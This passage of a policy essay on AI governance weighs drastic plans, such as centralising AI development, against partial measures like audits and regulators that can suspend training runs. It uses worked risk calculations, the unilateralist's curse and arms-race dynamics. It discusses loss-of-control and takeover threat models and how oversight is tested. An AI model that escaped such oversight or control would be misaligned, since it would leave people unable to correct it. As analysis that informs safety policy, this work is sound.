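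These promises are specific enough for outsiders to see whether the companies keep them, but they are modest. The Accord sets no date by which an auditor must finish, and a company that hired one on 31 December and ignored its findings would have met the deadline. The Accord also creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce it. The Accord's text acknowledges that governments might eventually turn the measures into law.

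Britain's proposal would reach further but is at an earlier stage. On 30 November 2026, Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact", which Britain hopes to agree during its presidency of the G20 in 2027. Its four aims are that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, that developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents, that independent experts can check how developers manage those risks, and that AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government is putting this ahead of a dedicated AI law at home.

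The G20 includes both the United States and China, so the Compact, unlike the Accord, could cover both sides of the main rivalry. But so far it is an invitation to negotiate. G20 agreements don't usually have legal force, and countries could endorse these aims while disagreeing about what "step in" requires.

| | Who would have to act | What they would have to do | What happens if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
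| Open Global Investment | AGI companies and their host government | Sell shares worldwide, follow the host's safety rules and respect foreign owners | Nothing yet, because nobody has adopted it |
| White House Accord | Six American companies | Set up controls, internal checks, outside audits and board oversight | Bad publicity, and perhaps a law later |
| Manchester Compact | G20 governments and, through them, developers | Keep humans in control, disclose risks and allow independent checks | Nothing yet, because nobody has agreed its terms |

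Someone who claims that the only choices are a single controller and a free-for-all has to show why these three don't count as alternatives, since the Accord at least is in operation. But a middle option that exists in December 2026 might not last until 2030. None of the three limits how fast a developer can advance or stops one from pulling ahead. The Accord's auditors will be checking companies that are still fairly evenly matched, and each can comply without giving up much. The Accord will face a harder test if one company finds that its AI can do all its research and an auditor advises it to wait while its competitors catch up.

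## Decide what to do when the argument may be right

After testing every premise, we will often still not know whether a forced dilemma about AI is right. We can have good reason to act without proof, just as people sensibly insure houses that will probably never burn down. But even when so much is at stake, the mere possibility that the argument is right doesn't justify a drastic remedy, because it is also possible that the remedy would start a war or create a permanent tyranny.

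*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that ignoring warnings about dangerous AI would be foolish, even for someone who thinks they are probably unfounded. It adds that a danger that is hard to conceive of is not necessarily improbable, and gives the example of viruses before modern medicine. That is a good reason to take the danger into account, but we still have to work out how much to give up to avoid it.

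### Compare the risks

Suppose for now that all disasters are equally bad, whether they are extinction, permanent tyranny or a devastating war. Suppose also that if people do nothing to make the middle course safer, it has a 30% chance of ending in disaster. Partial measures, such as inspections and limits on the largest training runs, would remove 40% of that risk, leaving 18%. Drastic action is then justified only if its total chance of disaster is below 18%.

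The total has to include everything that could go wrong. Suppose that an attempt to impose central control has a 5% chance of starting a devastating war. If there is no war, it has a 60% chance of succeeding, and a world under central control has a 5% chance of catastrophe and a 10% chance of permanent tyranny. If the attempt fizzles out, the world falls back on partial measures and their 18% risk. The total is

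0.05 + 0.95 × (0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.18) ≈ 20%.

The plan fails the test, even though it would cut the risk of catastrophe from 18% to 5% if it succeeded. An advocate who mentions only the 5% leaves out most of the plan's risk.

In a strict forced dilemma, catastrophe is certain in the middle and partial measures are useless, so a plan passes if its risk is below 100%. The same plan would then carry a 52% risk, because a failed attempt would end in catastrophe, but it would still pass, as would a plan with a 99% chance of disaster. This is how thoughtful people can come to accept extremely dangerous plans, as Yudkowsky did in 2022.

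The table shows the risk that a drastic plan has to beat as the two main inputs change.

| Chance of catastrophe if people leave the middle alone | Partial measures remove nothing | They remove 40% of the risk | They remove 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 6% | 2% |
| 30% | 30% | 18% | 6% |
| 60% | 60% | 36% | 12% |
| 100% | 100% | 60% | 20% |

The central-control plan above is better than partial measures only if those measures would leave a risk of more than about 22%. Our original answer was therefore a close call. It reverses if the chance of catastrophe is 37% instead of 30%, if partial measures remove only a quarter of the risk, or if the chance of tyranny is 5% instead of 10%.

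People argue mostly about how likely catastrophe is, but how well partial measures work can matter more. If those measures remove none of the risk, the plan passes the test when the chance of catastrophe exceeds 22%, but if they remove 80%, it fails even when catastrophe is otherwise certain.

The comparison also leaves out losses that aren't disasters, such as the medicines people would go without during a long halt to AI research. A plan that passes by one percentage point might not be worth those losses.

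### When some disasters are worse than others

Most people don't think extinction, tyranny and war are equally bad. If we count tyranny as half as bad as extinction, the central-control plan's risk falls from 20% to the equivalent of 17.5%, and it narrowly passes. If we count permanent tyranny as twice as bad as extinction, the figure rises to 26%. Two people who agree on every probability could therefore still disagree about the plan because they weigh the outcomes differently.

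Such rankings can justify enormous gambles. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes a warning from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang about the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red", which implied that losing to the enemy was worse than risking nuclear war. If racing to build superintelligence would reduce the chance of a rival dominating the world from 40% to 15%, an official who thought such domination as bad as extinction could accept up to 25 percentage points of extra extinction risk. The limit would fall to 2.5 points if the official thought domination a tenth as bad.

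*Against racing to AGI* notes that extinction may be substantially worse than a rival's dominance, but leaves this out when it compares the two. Its case against racing may therefore be stronger than its figures suggest.

### The unilateralist's curse

So far we have assumed that one group makes the decision, but several groups may each be able to take a drastic step alone. Suppose a step would do more harm than good, and ten groups each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging it justified. The chance that at least one of them acts is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

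*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) models this problem. Every group in the model wants what is best for everyone. Each group estimates the value of an act, with a random error that averages zero, and acts if its estimate is above zero. The most optimistic group therefore decides for all the others. If the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, a single group acts wrongly 16% of the time. With four groups, at least one acts wrongly about half the time.

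One of their historical examples is Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner. Many people could have released rabbits in Australia, but in 1859 Austin did so, reportedly saying that a few could do little harm. The rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

Real AI developers wouldn't make fully independent errors, because many of them read the same research and talk to the same people. If all ten groups always reached the same judgement, the chance of a wrong act would fall from 40% to 5%, but when they were wrong, no group would object.

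One of the three remedies Bostrom and colleagues suggest is for the groups to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This can be slow, some of the evidence may be dangerous to share, and people often still disagree afterwards.

Each group can also discount its own estimate by assuming that it is the most optimistic group and asking whether the act still looks worthwhile. A careful bidder at an auction does the same, because the winner is usually someone who overestimated the prize. In a version of the model where the true values of acts vary as widely as the errors, a lone group should act on any estimate above zero, but each of four groups should act only on an estimate above 1.

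The third remedy is to keep one's own opinion but let others decide what to do. A group could obey existing law or accept a majority vote among those able to act. If it can't consult the others, it can try to predict how they would vote. If each of ten groups has an independent 5% chance of wrongly voting for the act, the chance that six or more would do so is about three in a million. American biologists did something similar in mid-1974, when they agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA (DNA that combines genes from different sources) until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the work.

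### When deferring is dangerous

Requiring everybody's consent creates the opposite problem. If ten countries must all ratify a treaty that would do good, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly rejecting it, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will block it. Bostrom and his co-authors cite the United Nations Security Council, where one member's veto can spoil an initiative, as a real case. A majority vote protects against both kinds of error.

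A vote can also leave out people who should be included. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some groups can't carry out an act because they decided long ago that it was a bad idea and never developed the means. A vote among companies able to build superintelligence would exclude everyone who had judged it too dangerous to attempt, as well as the billions of people who would live with the result.

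A lone dissenter is sometimes right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most others with access presumably thought a leak would do harm, so if Ellsberg had deferred to them, the public would not have learned what the papers contained. Bostrom and his co-authors reply that the majority view might change if we also counted outsiders' votes. They add that people may remember lone dissenters' successes better than their failures. A forum post called *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* complains that people invoke the curse especially when they want to stop someone else from acting.

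These examples suggest different rules for different acts. A group that wants to disable every rival AI project should defer to others, because a mistake could start a war and nobody could undo it. An employee who wants to reveal that a company hid a dangerous test result has much less reason to defer to colleagues, because the people at risk would probably want to know.

### When belief in a dilemma helps make it true

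The 30% chance of catastrophe in our example can change, because it partly depends on what rivals believe about each other. Political scientists describe a *security dilemma*, in which the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* credits Robert Jervis with explaining how this can lead states with compatible goals into competition and even war. In *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis argued that states are more likely to cooperate when each expects the other to.

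*Against racing to AGI* gives simple payoffs for two states deciding whether to race to AGI. Each gets 3 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Racing is never worse than holding back and is better whenever the rival races, so a small suspicion that the rival will race is enough to start a race.

Suppose we lower the lone racer's payoff from 3 to 2, because a state that rushes ahead alone can still lose control of its AI. A state should then race only if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to race. If a series of alarming speeches raises both states' estimates from 40% to 60%, both will race, as each thought the other probably would, and each will get 1 instead of 3.

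False beliefs about rivals have driven arms programmes. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022) describes the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when leading American experts thought the Soviet Union was ahead in intercontinental missiles. By 1961, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had four and the United States about forty. The rush to build these missiles hastened the point at which a president would have only minutes to respond to a warning of attack.

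The same article says that Hitler decided in June 1942 against a crash programme to build an atomic bomb. It still concludes that the scientists who feared a German bomb were right, given what they knew, to press ahead with an American one that year. So a state needs good intelligence about its rivals, because if it always assumed there was no race, it would eventually miss a real one.

Several recent studies claim that talk of an "AI race" between the United States and China is having this kind of effect. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how American technology companies used the idea to seek government contracts and oppose regulation. It finds that China's main AI plan doesn't mention AGI and focuses on spreading AI through the economy. The Chinese government also hasn't pooled the country's computing power, as a serious state effort to build AGI would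 require. At a 2025 meeting in Shanghai, one Chinese participant said the American AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, made it very hard to argue for safety rules in China.

This is direct evidence that the framing can weaken restraint on the other side, though it is only one person's account. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes the effect inside the United States, where politicians cite the race as a reason for light regulation. Senator Ted Cruz, for example, said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it rather than adopt European-style rules. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026) suggests that the framing's accuracy matters less than its power to become self-fulfilling.

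Experimental evidence is more mixed. In a survey experiment reported in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, most short messages about AI competition barely changed Americans' preferences. The exception was a message that reduced support for more US investment in military AI by 27%. A few paragraphs may have little effect on most voters, but the officials who make these decisions hear the same story for years.

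The race experiment mentioned earlier, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 338 people play in pairs. In each round, a player could move one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely. Unsafe moves paid more immediately but increased the player's chance of a setback after winning or tying. Raising the maximum chance of a setback from 60% to 90% did not significantly change how often players moved unsafely. An exploratory analysis found that they were more likely to move unsafely right after their opponent had. If AI developers behave the same way, showing them that their rivals are being careful might do more good than warning them again about the danger.

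Rivals don't always react to each other so closely. According to War on the Rocks, three studies of the arms race during the Cold War came out of growing concern that this "action-reaction" theory had distorted American policy. If a state builds weapons mainly for domestic reasons, its rival's restraint will have little effect on how many it builds.

It is therefore worth checking whether the other side is racing before acting as though it is. *Against racing to AGI* argued in 2025 that there was no true race yet, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and developers published many of their best models. If these conditions change, the case that a race exists becomes stronger. Anyone proposing a drastic plan should also include the chance of provoking a race in the plan's total risk, as Critch did for companies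 that intend to shut down their rivals.

### Reversible steps and the last chance

A drastic plan can pass the risk test and still be wrong to carry out today, because people may know more later. Suppose our 30% is the average of two equally likely cases, a dangerous world with a 50% chance of catastrophe and a fairly safe one with a 10% chance. Partial measures reduce these risks to 30% and 6%, which average 18% as before. A drastic plan has a 15% total risk in either world, so it passes.

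Now suppose people will find out in three years which world they live in. They can use partial measures until then and adopt the drastic plan only if the world is dangerous. Their risk is then the average of 15% and 6%, or 10.5%, which is lower than if they act now. Being able to change course later reduces their risk by 4.5 percentage points.

Supporters of the drastic plan may object that waiting could mean losing the last chance to carry it out. In three years, a rival might be impossible to stop, or the AI companies might be too powerful to regulate. In this example, acting now is better if the plan has more than a 60% chance of becoming impossible by then. If the evidence in three years points to the right world only 80% of the time, acting now is better if that chance is above about 41%. Waiting could also add risk if a catastrophe might happen during the three years.

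Nielsen (2025) writes in *ASI existential risk* that people mostly allow technological innovation and respond to problems as they arise, as they did with the Montreal Protocol after the discovery of the ozone hole. He expects this approach to work well for AI in the short term, but thinks it may be too slow for superintelligence, because a sudden jump in ability could overwhelm institutions before they adapt.

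Governments can partly meet this objection by choosing early steps that keep the drastic option open. For example, they could record where the largest collections of AI chips are, agree on how to suspend a training run, and practise doing it. They can stop preparing if the danger proves small, and they can act much faster than an unprepared government if it proves large.

Biologists have taken such a step. Scientists who had been working towards *mirror bacteria*, whose molecules would be mirror images of normal ones, realised that immune systems might not recognise the bacteria. Many of these scientists published a warning and gave up the work. They could resume it if somebody showed it was safe, but nobody could remove the bacteria once they had spread.

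Leaving AI developers alone can have irreversible results. When a developer publishes a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it behaves, people can keep copies forever. Nielsen reports that the biologist Kevin Esvelt needed only a few hundred dollars to retrain such a model to give far more help with dangerous germs. A law that delays publication for six months is easier to reverse than publication.

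A restriction needs the same scrutiny, because a temporary power may be hard to end. An agency with thousands of employees will have reasons to ask for a renewal, and politicians may fear being blamed if they refuse and something goes wrong. An expiry date gives more protection if the agency has to justify the renewal to an independent body that can reject it.

### A record sheet

Writing the estimates down makes it harder to change them later to suit a conclusion. Ideally, a supporter and a critic of the proposal each write down their estimates before seeing the other's, then investigate where they disagree most.

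In this invented example, a parliamentary committee is considering whether to merge a country's four leading AI companies into a permanent national project. Supporters say that otherwise one of the companies will lose control of a superintelligence. The committee fills in the sheet in January 2027.

| Entry | Estimate or answer | What would raise it | What would lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | To the end of 2034 | | |
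| Exhaustiveness: the only workable options are to merge the companies or leave them alone | 10% | Courts rule that a regulator can't stop a training run | Another country's regulator stops one successfully |
| Strongest omitted option | A regulator that can suspend training runs, with powers that expire after three years | | |
| Collapse: a company loses control of its AI | 25% if nothing changes, 15% with the regulator | A company ignores an auditor who tells it to pause | All four companies pause when the regulator asks |
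| Ranking: how bad a seizure of power would be, if losing control of AI counts as 1 | 0.8 | Evidence that AI would keep the new rulers in power for centuries | Evidence that they would probably fall within decades |
| Price: the merger's total risk, after weighting | 15.7% | Rival countries stop publishing models and forbid researchers to leave | Parliament and the courts get their own access to the project's AI |
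| Review date | 30 June 2027, or immediately if AI begins doing all the research at one company | | |

To reach the 15.7%, the committee estimated that the merger has a 70% chance of going through. If it does, they put the chance of losing control of the AI at 8%, including the effect of any foreign race the merger provokes, and the chance that somebody uses the project to seize power at 10%. If the merger stalls, the country falls back on the regulator, with a weighted risk of 15%. The total weighted risk is 0.7 × (0.08 + 0.8 × 0.10) + 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.157.

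The merger and the regulator come out almost equal, at 15.7% and 15%, and the committee's guesses aren't nearly accurate enough to distinguish them. The committee chooses the regulator because the country could still merge the companies later but would find it very hard to split a national project back into four.

Before June, the regulator tests its inspectors by asking one company to hide a training run from them. If the inspectors miss it, the committee might raise its estimate of the risk under a regulator from 15% to 22%. Its estimate for the merger would rise too, but only to 17.8%, so the committee would have a good reason to change its mind.
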